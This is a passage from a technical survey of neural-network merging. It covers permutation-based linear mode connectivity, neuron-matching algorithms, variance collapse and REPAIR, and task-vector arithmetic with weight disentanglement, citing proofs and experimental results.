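Ainsworth and colleagues object that this resemblance is not evidence of linear mode connectivity. Independent solutions could have barriers like those from scrambled neurons and still belong to several families that no reordering would connect. The resemblance is especially weak evidence for the deep networks, because nearly every barrier is as high as it can go. The comparison does establish that neuron order alone can produce barriers of the observed size. Showing that it is the only cause requires a method that finds the right order and removes the barrier.

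### Proofs for very wide networks

Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for networks with one hidden layer before any training. Let the network have $h$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, with every weight drawn at random from a fixed range. For two such networks A and B, there is very likely an order of B's neurons for which every point $\theta_\alpha$ between A and the reordered B satisfies

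$$\Big| f(x;\theta_\alpha) - \big[(1-\alpha) f(x;\theta_A) + \alpha f(x;\theta_B)\big] \Big| = \tilde{O}\left(h^{-\frac{1}{2d+4}}\right)$$

at a given input $x$ of standard length. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The left side is the gap between the merged network and a weighted ensemble of the two originals, so the theorem says that averaging weights and averaging outputs come to the same thing in a wide enough network.

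The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Treat each neuron's incoming weights as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and divide that space into small cells.
2. With enough neurons, the two networks have nearly the same number of neurons in each cell.
3. Pair the neurons within each cell, and pair the few left over at random.
4. Averaging two neurons from the same cell gives a neuron that behaves almost like either of them. The outgoing weights can then be averaged harmlessly, since the output is linear in them once the hidden activations agree.

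The number of cells grows exponentially with $d$, which makes the theorem very weak in practice. If we ignore the hidden factors, halving the error bound takes $2^{2d+4}$ times as many neurons. That is 64 times as many for a network with one input and about $10^{473}$ times as many for a network that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) extended the result to trained networks with one hidden layer. They relied on earlier work on the mean-field regime, in which the layer is very wide and SGD takes very small steps. In this regime, each neuron evolves almost independently of the others, as if drawn at random from a distribution that changes during training. The neurons of two networks trained for the same time on the same task are therefore two large samples from the same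 distribution. The researchers used optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection of points to another while moving the points as little as possible, to work out how closely two such samples can be paired.

According to the theorem, for any chosen tolerance, sufficiently wide networks can with high probability be reordered so that the merged network's output is within that tolerance of the ensemble's for almost every input. The loss barrier is then small too. The theorem requires bounded data and a bounded $\phi$, such as the sigmoid. The bound on $\phi$ excludes relu, although Ferbach and colleagues expect this requirement can be loosened.

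For deeper networks, they had to assume that the weights of different neurons in a layer are independent of one another. This holds at initialization, but nobody had shown that it survives training. Even with that assumption, the width a layer needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer before:

$$m_\ell \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m_{\ell-1}},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the required width of layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. With five inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, again ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs $10^5$ neurons and the second needs $10^{100{,}000}$. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable when the neurons are independent draws spread over all the available dimensions.

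These numbers may not apply to real networks if training concentrates the neurons' weights near a space of fewer dimensions, where two networks' neurons are easier to match. Ferbach and colleagues found some support for this in networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST at different learning rates. Matching tended to work worse when the weights filled more dimensions, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate.

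The proofs make the conjecture believable for very wide, shallow networks, but they give almost no evidence about the networks people train, which are deeper and far narrower than those the theorems cover.

### Three ways to match neurons

The conjecture had lacked a fast method for finding a good order of neurons, and Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three. Each keeps model A fixed and reorders the neurons of model B.

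Activation matching pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. Run both networks on $n$ training examples, and for one layer put the activations into matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. The best order minimizes the total squared difference between the activations:

$$P = \arg\min_{P} \left\| Z_A - P Z_B \right\|^2 = \arg\max_{P} \left\langle P,\ Z_A Z_B^\top \right\rangle,$$

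where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Entry $(i, j)$ of $Z_A Z_B^\top$ is the payoff for pairing neuron $i$ of A with neuron $j$ of B. Choosing one partner for every neuron so that the payoffs add up to as much as possible is a linear assignment problem, the same problem as assigning workers to jobs when the value of each worker in each job is known. Standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, and each layer can be matched separately. Earlier researchers had used much the same method, and Ainsworth and colleagues derived it from least-squares regression.

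In the $|x|$ example, with $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ as data, each neuron of the original is active on only one input, and the neuron in the same position in the swapped copy is active only on the other. Pairing the neurons by position scores 0 and pairing them crosswise scores 2, so activation matching picks the crosswise pairing, which undoes the swap.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so the closest arrangement is also the one with the largest inner product with A's weights. Leaving out the constants $b_\ell$, a network with $L$ weight matrices gives the problem

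$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}} \ \left\langle W_A^{(1)}, P_1 W_B^{(1)}\right\rangle + \left\langle W_A^{(2)}, P_2 W_B^{(2)} P_1^\top\right\rangle + \dots + \left\langle W_A^{(L)}, W_B^{(L)} P_{L-1}^\top\right\rangle.$$

With one hidden layer, $P_1$ is the only permutation to choose, and choosing it is another linear assignment problem. With two or more, each weight matrix between hidden layers has a permutation on both sides. The value of a pairing in one layer then depends on the pairings in the next, so there is no fixed table of scores for the pairings.

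Ainsworth and colleagues proved that weight matching is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, an NP-hard problem in which the same permutation appears on both sides of a matrix. Weight matching allows the two permutations to differ. But adding a large multiple of the identity to one of the matrices and subtracting it from the other makes every solution with different permutations worse than every solution with equal ones. A fast algorithm for weight matching would therefore also solve quadratic assignment quickly.

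The way out is to give up on the best answer and improve one layer at a time.

1. Start with every layer of B in its original order.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and hold the orders of all other layers fixed.
3. Find the best $P_\ell$. This is now a linear assignment problem with payoffs $W_A^{(\ell)} P_{\ell-1} (W_B^{(\ell)})^\top + (W_A^{(\ell+1)})^\top P_{\ell+1} W_B^{(\ell+1)}$, in which the first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones.
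4. Go through the layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

The procedure must stop, because every change raises the total and there are finitely many orders, but it may not find the best one. It took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged a pair of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the merged network reached about 7% accuracy after a single pass and 51% when they let the procedure run until it stopped.

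Their third method searches for the order of B's neurons that minimizes the loss of the merged network at the midpoint, $\mathcal{L}\big(\tfrac12(\theta_A + \pi(\theta_B))\big)$. Gradient descent cannot search over orders directly because they are discrete, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, a way of training through steps that have no useful gradient. It keeps a free set of weights $\tilde\theta$ that need not be a reordering of B. At each step, weight matching finds the reordering of B closest to $\tilde\theta$, and the method measures the midpoint loss using that reordering. It then computes the gradient as though $\tilde\theta$ had been used instead, and updates $\tilde\theta$. The free weights start at $\theta_A$, so the first reordering is the weight-matching answer. This method gave the lowest barriers but was by far the slowest, since every step includes a matching and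 a pass through the network.

### Where matching removes the barrier

All three methods brought the barrier to zero between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original.

Entezari and colleagues had already found some zero barriers on MNIST for shallow networks. The result for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was more surprising. At its normal width, a barrier remained after weight matching. The barrier shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the network, in one case to 32 times the normal width, and it reached zero for the wide versions. They believe this was the first zero-barrier line between two independently trained residual networks. VGG-16 also had lower barriers at larger widths, though the widest version they wanted to train did not fit in memory.

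Weight matching may fail at normal width either because it misses a good ordering of the neurons or because narrow networks differ in ways that no reordering can fix. Ainsworth and colleagues lean toward a combination of the two. They consider permutations a necessary part of the explanation but suspect that more general linear relationships connect the activations of independently trained networks.

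On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 at normal width, matching reduced the barrier by 67% compared with plain averaging, but the remaining barrier was still large. The paper suggests that a wider network might close the gap, as it did on CIFAR-10, but does not test this.

Matching also failed early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues measured the barrier between fully connected networks at successive points in training, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it started high and fell gradually. They conclude that linear connectivity develops during training and is not a property of the architecture. This is in tension with the theorem about untrained networks but does not contradict it, because the theorem requires enormous widths. They also cite Benzing and colleagues, who applied an order found at the end of training to the networks' starting weights and found no barrier there either, so a good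 order can exist before the matching methods can find it.

Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network, because there are too many neuron orderings to check, so a failed search does not refute it. They list several other failures, including VGG networks on MNIST, networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with few permutation symmetries. The networks they merged successfully were all fully connected or convolutional, and they did not test transformers.

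They also adapted weight matching to more than two models, which comes closer to the conjecture's claim that each model needs only one reordering of its neurons. Merging five MNIST networks gave a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 for the best of the five. The merged network's accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with 98.5% to 98.7% for the originals, but its predicted probabilities were better calibrated.

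### Variance collapse

Averaging deep networks of ordinary design gave poor results even after their neurons were matched. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of the averaged networks to find out why. The team included all four researchers who had made the conjecture.

They measured how much each neuron's activation varied from one input to another. In the merged networks, this variance shrank layer by layer. It was almost zero in the last layers of a 35-layer fully connected network, and it had dropped by more than a factor of ten in VGG and ResNet-50. A neuron whose activation hardly varies carries little information about the input, so a network with such neurons in its final layers can barely distinguish one image from another.

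The cause lies in the statistics of averaging. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the values that two matched first-layer neurons compute before $\phi$ is applied. The merged neuron computes $\tfrac12(X_1 + X_2)$ at the midpoint. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Averaging perfectly matched neurons, with $\rho = 1$, loses no variance. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of only about 0.4 between matched neurons, which by the formula leaves 70% of the variance. The formula is exact only in the first layer, but if every layer kept 70%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. In the extreme case, the $|x|$ example before the swap is undone, each averaged neuron combines $x$ with $-x$, so the correlation is $-1$ and all the variance disappears.

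This explains why depth was so harmful in Entezari and colleagues' experiments. It also means that, at least at ordinary widths, independently trained networks do not contain the same neurons in a different order. Jordan and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of two ResNet-50s after matching and found that some pairs looked nearly identical while others had no close counterpart.

Their remedy, which they call REPAIR, gives each neuron of the merged network back the spread it should have. For interpolation weight $\alpha$, the target mean and standard deviation lie between those of the two originals:

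$$\mathbb{E}[X_\alpha] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X_1] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_2], \qquad \mathrm{std}(X_\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{std}(X_1) + \alpha\,\mathrm{std}(X_2).$$

The method measures these statistics in the two original networks using about 5,000 training examples. It then runs the examples through the merged network, and rescales and shifts each neuron to match its target. The corrections can be folded into the existing weights, so the final network has the same architecture and needs no more compute to run. For a first-layer neuron with $\rho = 0.4$, the correction at the midpoint multiplies the neuron by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. REPAIR requires no further gradient descent.

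The table shows the accuracy of the midpoint between two matched networks before and after the correction.

| Network and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18s scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the correction nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet, the averaged ResNet-50 was still 20 percentage points less accurate than the original networks, and doubling the width reduced the gap to 13 points. With the correction, the barrier between VGG networks no longer grew with depth. Rescaling without matching neurons helped near the two ends of the line, but the midpoint needed both.

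Variance collapse also explained a conflict between earlier results. In 2020, Singh and Jaggi used a flexible matching method, in which a neuron can correspond to a weighted mixture of several others, but still found a 16-point barrier between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Ainsworth and colleagues used simpler matching and reported a barrier of zero between wide ResNet-20s. Jordan and colleagues traced the difference to a design change unrelated to matching.

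Standard residual networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron using statistics stored during training. The scaling is fixed after training, so it cannot make up for variance lost in averaging. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with layer normalization, which recomputes the scale of a layer's activations for every input and can stop the loss of variance from building up. At eight times the normal width, Jordan and colleagues got a midpoint accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%. Ainsworth and colleagues used standard networks with batch normalization for their ImageNet result, which also depended on recomputing the stored statistics after merging, as Jordan and colleagues had suggested to them.

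REPAIR is stronger evidence that independently trained networks can be combined than it is for the conjecture. The conjecture is about the straight line between two networks whose neurons have been matched, and the networks REPAIR rescales generally lie off that line. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some correction of this kind seems necessary at practical widths unless the network uses layer normalization.

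## The case that task vectors add when each changes the output only on its own inputs

Shared training history and neuron matching explain why the loss can stay low between two models, usually ones trained on the same task. Task vectors come from different tasks, so a model built from several of them has to process traffic signs like the model fine-tuned on traffic signs, for example, and satellite photographs like the model fine-tuned on those. In the weight-disentanglement account, it can do this when each vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs.

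### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco and colleagues found three uses for task vectors. Adding several to the base model improved it on all their tasks at once. Subtracting one made the model worse at that vector's task and changed its behaviour on other tasks only a little. When four tasks are related as "A is to B as C is to D", combining the vectors for three of them could improve the model on the fourth without any training data from it.

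The benchmark for adding and subtracting task vectors consists of eight image-classification tasks: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, and two sets of satellite or aerial photographs. The base model is CLIP, pretrained to match images with text.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reran the benchmark on three versions of CLIP that use vision transformers, which read an image as a series of patches. They fine-tuned each version for 2,000 steps per task, then added all eight task vectors with a common scaling factor, chosen from 21 values between 0 and 1 using held-out data. With the ViT-B/32 version, average accuracy rose from 48.4% for the base model to 71.4% for the combined model. Normalized accuracy, which divides the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged 76.5%. The combined model therefore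 lost nearly a quarter of the single-task models' accuracy, while the largest version, ViT-L/14, lost about a tenth.

For subtraction, the chosen factor was the one that most lowered accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on ImageNet, the control. On average over the eight tasks, subtraction lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 48.4% to 24.0% on the target task and from 63.4% to 60.7% on ImageNet.

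### What perfect task arithmetic would be

To say how far these results fall short of the ideal, one has to define the ideal. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give each task $t$ a support $\mathcal{D}_t$, the set of inputs that belong to it, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. Each task vector gets its own scaling coefficient $\alpha_t$, in place of the single $\lambda$ used so far. A network has the task arithmetic property if

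$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t, \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks,} \end{cases}$$

for every choice of coefficients in some set $\mathcal{A}$.

The left side is the output of the combined model. The first line means that the other seven vectors have no effect on the output when the input is a traffic sign. The second means that an image from outside all eight tasks gets the same output as before any fine-tuning. The property is claimed only for coefficients in the set $\mathcal{A}$, which has to include negative values for the property to cover subtraction.

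For subtraction, the second line guarantees that performance on the control task won't drop, but neither line guarantees that performance on the target task will, since $f(x;\theta_0 - \tau_t)$ may be any function on task $t$'s inputs.

The property is incompatible with the analogies. If the fourth task's inputs lie outside the supports of the other three, the second line requires the output on those inputs to match the base model's, so no combination of the three vectors could improve it. The analogies work only because task vectors change the output on inputs outside their own tasks. The property therefore describes two of the three uses that Ilharco and colleagues found.

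### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement as the possibility of splitting the combined model's output into separate pieces:

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x;\ \alpha_t\tau_t) + g_0(x).$$

The piece $g_t$ depends only on task $t$'s vector and is zero for every input outside $\mathcal{D}_t$. The piece $g_0$ depends on no task vector and is zero for every input that belongs to a task. So $g_t$ is the model's whole output on an input from task $t$, not just the change that fine-tuning made.

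This is the task arithmetic property in another form. Suppose the property holds. Let $g_t$ equal $f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)$ on task $t$'s inputs and zero elsewhere, and let $g_0$ equal the base model's output on inputs that belong to no task and zero elsewhere. At most one of these functions is nonzero on any input, so their sum equals the right-hand side of the property.

For the converse, suppose the output splits into such pieces. On an input from task $t$, every piece but $g_t$ vanishes, so the output is $g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)$, which doesn't depend on the other coefficients. Setting those to zero therefore gives the model with $\tau_t$ alone without changing the output, which proves the first line of the property. On an input from no task, the output is $g_0(x)$, which contains no coefficients, so setting them all to zero gives the second line. This only works if $\mathcal{A}$ includes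 the settings where these coefficients are zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write out only the first direction and call the equivalence trivial.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, makes this concrete:

$$f(x; a, b) = a^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + b^2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

The base model has $a = b = 1$ and computes $|x|$. Task 1 consists of positive inputs with the right answer $9x$, and task 2 of negative inputs with the right answer $4|x|$. On positive inputs the second term is zero, so training on task 1 changes only $a$, from 1 to 3. Training on task 2 changes only $b$, from 1 to 2. The task vectors are $\tau_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\tau_2 = (0, 1)$, and the combined model computes

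$$(1 + 2\alpha_1)^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + (1 + \alpha_2)^2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

The first term is $g_1$ and the second is $g_2$. The only input outside both tasks is 0, where the output is always 0. With both coefficients at 1, the model gives $9x$ on positive inputs and $4|x|$ on negative ones, matching each specialist on its own task.

The output is not linear in the weights. At $x = 2$, adding half of $\tau_1$ raises the output from 2 to 8, and adding all of $\tau_1$ raises it to 18. Disentanglement allows this, because it requires only that each task vector leave the output unchanged on the other tasks' inputs.

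The definition also doesn't require the model to do any task well, and even task vectors of length zero satisfy it. If training on task 1 had gone wrong and left $a$ at 0, the network would output 0 for every positive input, but the two terms would be just as separate.

Two task vectors can interfere when added, even if each one alone leaves the other task's outputs unchanged. If we keep the same two task vectors but add the term $(a-1)(b-1)$ to the network, each vector alone still doesn't affect the other task's outputs, because the term is zero whenever either weight is at its base value. But adding both vectors raises the output by 2 on every input. Song and Zheng write that addition relies on task vectors occupying roughly orthogonal subspaces, meaning that the vectors point in roughly perpendicular directions. The two vectors here are exactly perpendicular and still interfere, because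 the network multiplies their effects.

### Inputs that belong to two tasks

The assumption that tasks have separate inputs fits the image benchmark well, since the handwritten digits include no photographs of cars, but it fits language models badly. In Crisostomi's example of a coding model merged with a Japanese-speaking one, a request in Japanese to write a program belongs to both tasks.

Dropping the assumption and keeping the formula doesn't help. For an input in both supports, the first line would require the combined model to match each specialist's output, which is possible only if those outputs match each other. But the merge is meant to produce an answer that neither specialist would give. The same problem arises when one vector teaches a model to write code and another teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, because a prompt may ask for dangerous code. *Compositional Generalization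 in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes the property as each component contributing "only on its own region of action", with the base model governing everything else, but a prompt for dangerous code lies in two regions.

A weaker condition makes sense on shared inputs: the changes that the two vectors make to the output should add up. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this on language models with up to 8 billion weights. They worked with logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If $\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(x)$ stands for the logits after adding $\alpha$ times one vector and $\beta$ times the other, the prediction without any interaction is

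$$\ell_{\text{add}}(x) = \ell_{\alpha,0}(x) + \ell_{0,\beta}(x) - \ell_{0,0}(x).$$

A disentangled model always meets this condition. On an input from the first task, the second vector has no effect, so $\ell_{0,\beta}$ equals $\ell_{0,0}$. These terms cancel, and the prediction is the output with the first vector alone. A model can also meet the condition when both vectors change the output on the same prompt, but such a model is not disentangled.

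Zhu and colleagues first rescaled the task vectors to equal length so that length alone would not make a vector look worse. They then converted the combined model's logits and the predicted logits into probabilities, measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were, and divided by how far the combined model had moved from the base. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the code and safety vectors interacted more than the code and mathematics vectors did, by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but only 0.1 on mathematics prompts.

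The template around the prompt also affected the gap. On a public set of code prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the same prompts were put in the instruction template used during fine-tuning, but was 12.5 with a chat template that fine-tuning had not used. The researchers had predicted a different result for the chat template. They cite a companion study that attributes the training template's effect to the ratio's denominator, not to a weaker interaction, so the template may hide interference without removing it.

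For language models, it is hard to tell which inputs belong to a task. The topic of a prompt is not enough to decide, and an evaluation that uses only the training format can miss interference that appears when users write prompts in other formats.

### Counting changed predictions

No real network satisfies the task arithmetic property exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far it is from doing so. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

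$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_t}\Big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t),\ f(x;\theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of task $t$'s inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the share of task 1 predictions that change when the second vector is added to the first, plus the corresponding share for task 2.

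Suppose each task has 100 test images. The model with both vectors added predicts differently from the model with only $\tau_1$ on 7 of the task 1 images, and differently from the model with only $\tau_2$ on 12 of the task 2 images. The error is $0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19$. Its maximum is 2 because it is a sum over two tasks.

This calculation doesn't use the correct labels. If all 7 changed predictions on task 1 went from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by 7 points and the disentanglement error would be the same. The error does limit how far accuracy can fall, since 7 changed predictions in 100 can lower it by at most 7 points. The error covers only the first line of the property, so it can be low even if the output changes a lot on inputs from outside both tasks.

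Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed the error for several pairs of tasks on a 20-by-20 grid of coefficients from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. For ViT-B/32, the error was very low in a small region around the base model and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. They use this to explain why the best scaling coefficient is usually below 1. It would also explain why Ilharco and colleagues found that task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning with small learning rates and few steps, which keeps the weights near the base model.

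Almost any network should have low error close to the base, because a tiny change in the weights alters few predictions. At $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0$, all the models in the formula are the base model, so the error is zero. The maps are informative because they show how far the region of low error extends. Addition is useful only if this region reaches coefficients large enough for each vector to make the model good at its task. The 71.4% average on the eight tasks suggests that in CLIP it more or less does.

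The maps look similar for other pretrained models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5-Base on film-review sentiment and on question answering, and found a clear region of low error around its base weights. Adding task vectors also worked in a convolutional CLIP and, with lower accuracy, in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet's class labels instead of captions.

### Adding task vectors without pretraining

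To test whether this is a general feature of large networks or a result of pretraining, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with vision transformers that started from random weights. They trained a network on each of the eight tasks and added all eight task vectors to the random starting weights. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Model | Random weights | Trained on one task | All eight vectors added |
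|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3% | 48.5% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2% | 18.0% | 4.8% |

When networks were trained without pretraining, adding their task vectors erased nearly all they had learned. ViT-B/32 reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but the combined model was barely better than the untrained one. The disentanglement error was high for every pair of tasks mapped. The paper concludes that weight disentanglement emerges during pretraining. It argues that an inability to learn the tasks cannot explain the failure, since the two smaller models learned most of them moderately well.

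The experiment is convincing evidence that pretraining matters for adding task vectors. It is weaker evidence that pretraining matters because of disentanglement, since starting from random weights changes several things. The networks are much less accurate on their own tasks than fine-tuned ones. They have probably also moved farther from their starting weights, since Neyshabur and colleagues' networks usually ended much farther apart when trained from scratch. Long task vectors could overshoot a region of low error even if a randomly initialized network had such a region.

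The shared-history account also predicts this failure. Starting from the same random weights was not enough for Frankle and colleagues' larger networks even on a single task, so it is unlikely to be enough for eight networks trained on different tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leave open how pretraining produces disentanglement.

### How much of the account is true by definition

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement the only requirement for task arithmetic, and Favero, one of those colleagues, repeats the claim in the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). If task arithmetic means the formal property, the claim is correct, but only because the two properties are the same condition written in two ways. The proof that each implies the other uses no fact about training, architecture or data. The equivalence therefore holds for any function with adjustable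 weights, including the two-weight function above, and we learn nothing about neural networks from it.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. They call disentanglement "more of a phenomenological description of the desired outcome" than an explanation of its cause. They define weight disentanglement with the two-line formula that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use for task arithmetic, so their paper doesn't distinguish the two ideas.

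If task arithmetic means producing a combined model that does well on every task, as practitioners want, then the claim that disentanglement is necessary and sufficient for it is false rather than true by definition. Disentanglement is not sufficient, because each vector may do badly on its own task. It is not strictly necessary either. The benchmark contains two sets of digits, and the vector for house numbers might well correct some mistakes on handwritten digits, which would count as interference but improve the model.

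Disentanglement guarantees that the combined model's accuracy on task $t$ equals that of the base model plus $\alpha_t\tau_t$ alone. When $\alpha_t$ is below 1, that second model is a weakened version of the specialist. The combined ViT-B/32 could therefore have lost accuracy because the vectors were scaled down, because they interfere with each other, or both. Normalized accuracy doesn't separate these effects because it compares the combined model with the specialists at full strength. The disentanglement error compares models at the same coefficients, so it isolates the interference.

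Measurements showed that a pretrained network with millions of weights can come close enough to weight disentanglement for eight task vectors to be worth adding, and that a network trained from random weights misses it completely. Neither result follows from the definition. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks come close because they use different internal features for different tasks, though they concede that real models rarely keep those features fully separate.

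## Is neuron matching what removes the loss barrier?

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that nearly all the networks SGD finds share one basin once their neurons are in the right order. Experiments have shown the narrower result that reordering can remove the barrier between some pairs of image classifiers. Some independently trained networks are linearly connected even without reordering.

### One order per pair or one per network

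Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that researchers had used the same words for claims of different strength. "Modulo permutation" means that one may reorder neurons first. In weak connectivity, every pair of networks has an order that connects them, but the order may depend on the pair. In strong connectivity, each network has a single order that works with every partner. If $\pi_{AB}$ is an order chosen for a pair and $\pi_A$ is an order chosen for network A alone, the two claims are

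$$\text{weak: } B_{\text{line}}\big(\theta_A,\ \pi_{AB}(\theta_B)\big) \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } B_{\text{line}}\big(\pi_A(\theta_A),\ \pi_B(\theta_B)\big) \approx 0$$

for all A and B in the set. Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them, so $\pi_{AB} = \pi_A^{-1}\pi_B$ connects the pair whenever strong orders exist.

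The difference between weak and strong connectivity matters with three or more networks. Even if the neurons of B and C can each be reordered to remove the barrier with A, weak connectivity allows a barrier between the reordered B and the reordered C, and the average of all three networks may perform poorly. All the reordered networks would lie in one basin only under strong connectivity.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured strong connectivity but proved only weak connectivity, and only for untrained networks. Most later experiments tested pairs of networks. Ainsworth and colleagues merged as many as 32 networks at once, but a good average of many networks doesn't show that every pair among them is connected. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak connectivity for sufficiently wide networks, but that there is very little evidence for strong connectivity.

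They tested the strong version by training three networks, A, B and C, matching A and B separately to C, and measuring the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B. This barrier fell as they widened VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but it stayed much higher than the barrier after matching A directly to B. They take the trend as the first evidence that strong connectivity may hold in very wide networks.

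Sharma and colleagues' main result supports an intermediate claim, simultaneous weak connectivity, in which a single reordering of neurons connects two networks at every stage of training. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, matched the neurons of the finished networks, and applied the same reordering to copies saved earlier in training. Before reordering, the error barrier between the finished networks was about 70%. After reordering, the barrier was between 3% and 8% at every stage. Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially" connected because the barrier drops so much, but these barriers would still fail the 2% test that Frankle and colleagues used.

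When Sharma and colleagues split each training run after it had become stable, the neuron order they had found for the original pair also connected the new copies.

A pruning experiment gives evidence, without averaging any weights, that neurons in different networks correspond. Sharma and colleagues pruned network A in rounds, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each time and retraining. They then deleted the weights at the same positions in network B and retrained B from an early point in its own training. When they first matched B's neurons to A's, B regained its full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights left. Without matching, it fell short at every level of pruning. The positions of A's surviving weights therefore helped identify which weights to keep in B, but only after the neurons were matched.

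### Solutions that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built two classifiers by hand that show why the conjecture has to be limited to networks that SGD finds. The inputs are two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and the correct label is positive when $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. Both classifiers have two hidden layers of two neurons each, and both solve the task perfectly.

| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
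|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 - x_1$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ | $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ |
| B | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and $1 + x_2$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ | $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ |

An output of zero or more counts as a positive label. The networks compute the same function, but A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while B tests them in the opposite order. Reordering neurons moves them only within a layer, so it cannot undo this difference.

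B's neurons have only four possible orders, so we can check them all. If we keep the first layer's order, the first-layer weights of A and B cancel, and the averaged network outputs −1 for every input. If we swap the first layer's neurons, the averaged network outputs $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, which gives a positive label whenever $x_1 \le x_2$. Swapping the second layer's neurons changes neither result. In all four cases, the averaged network mislabels a quarter of the square, although neither original network makes any mistakes.

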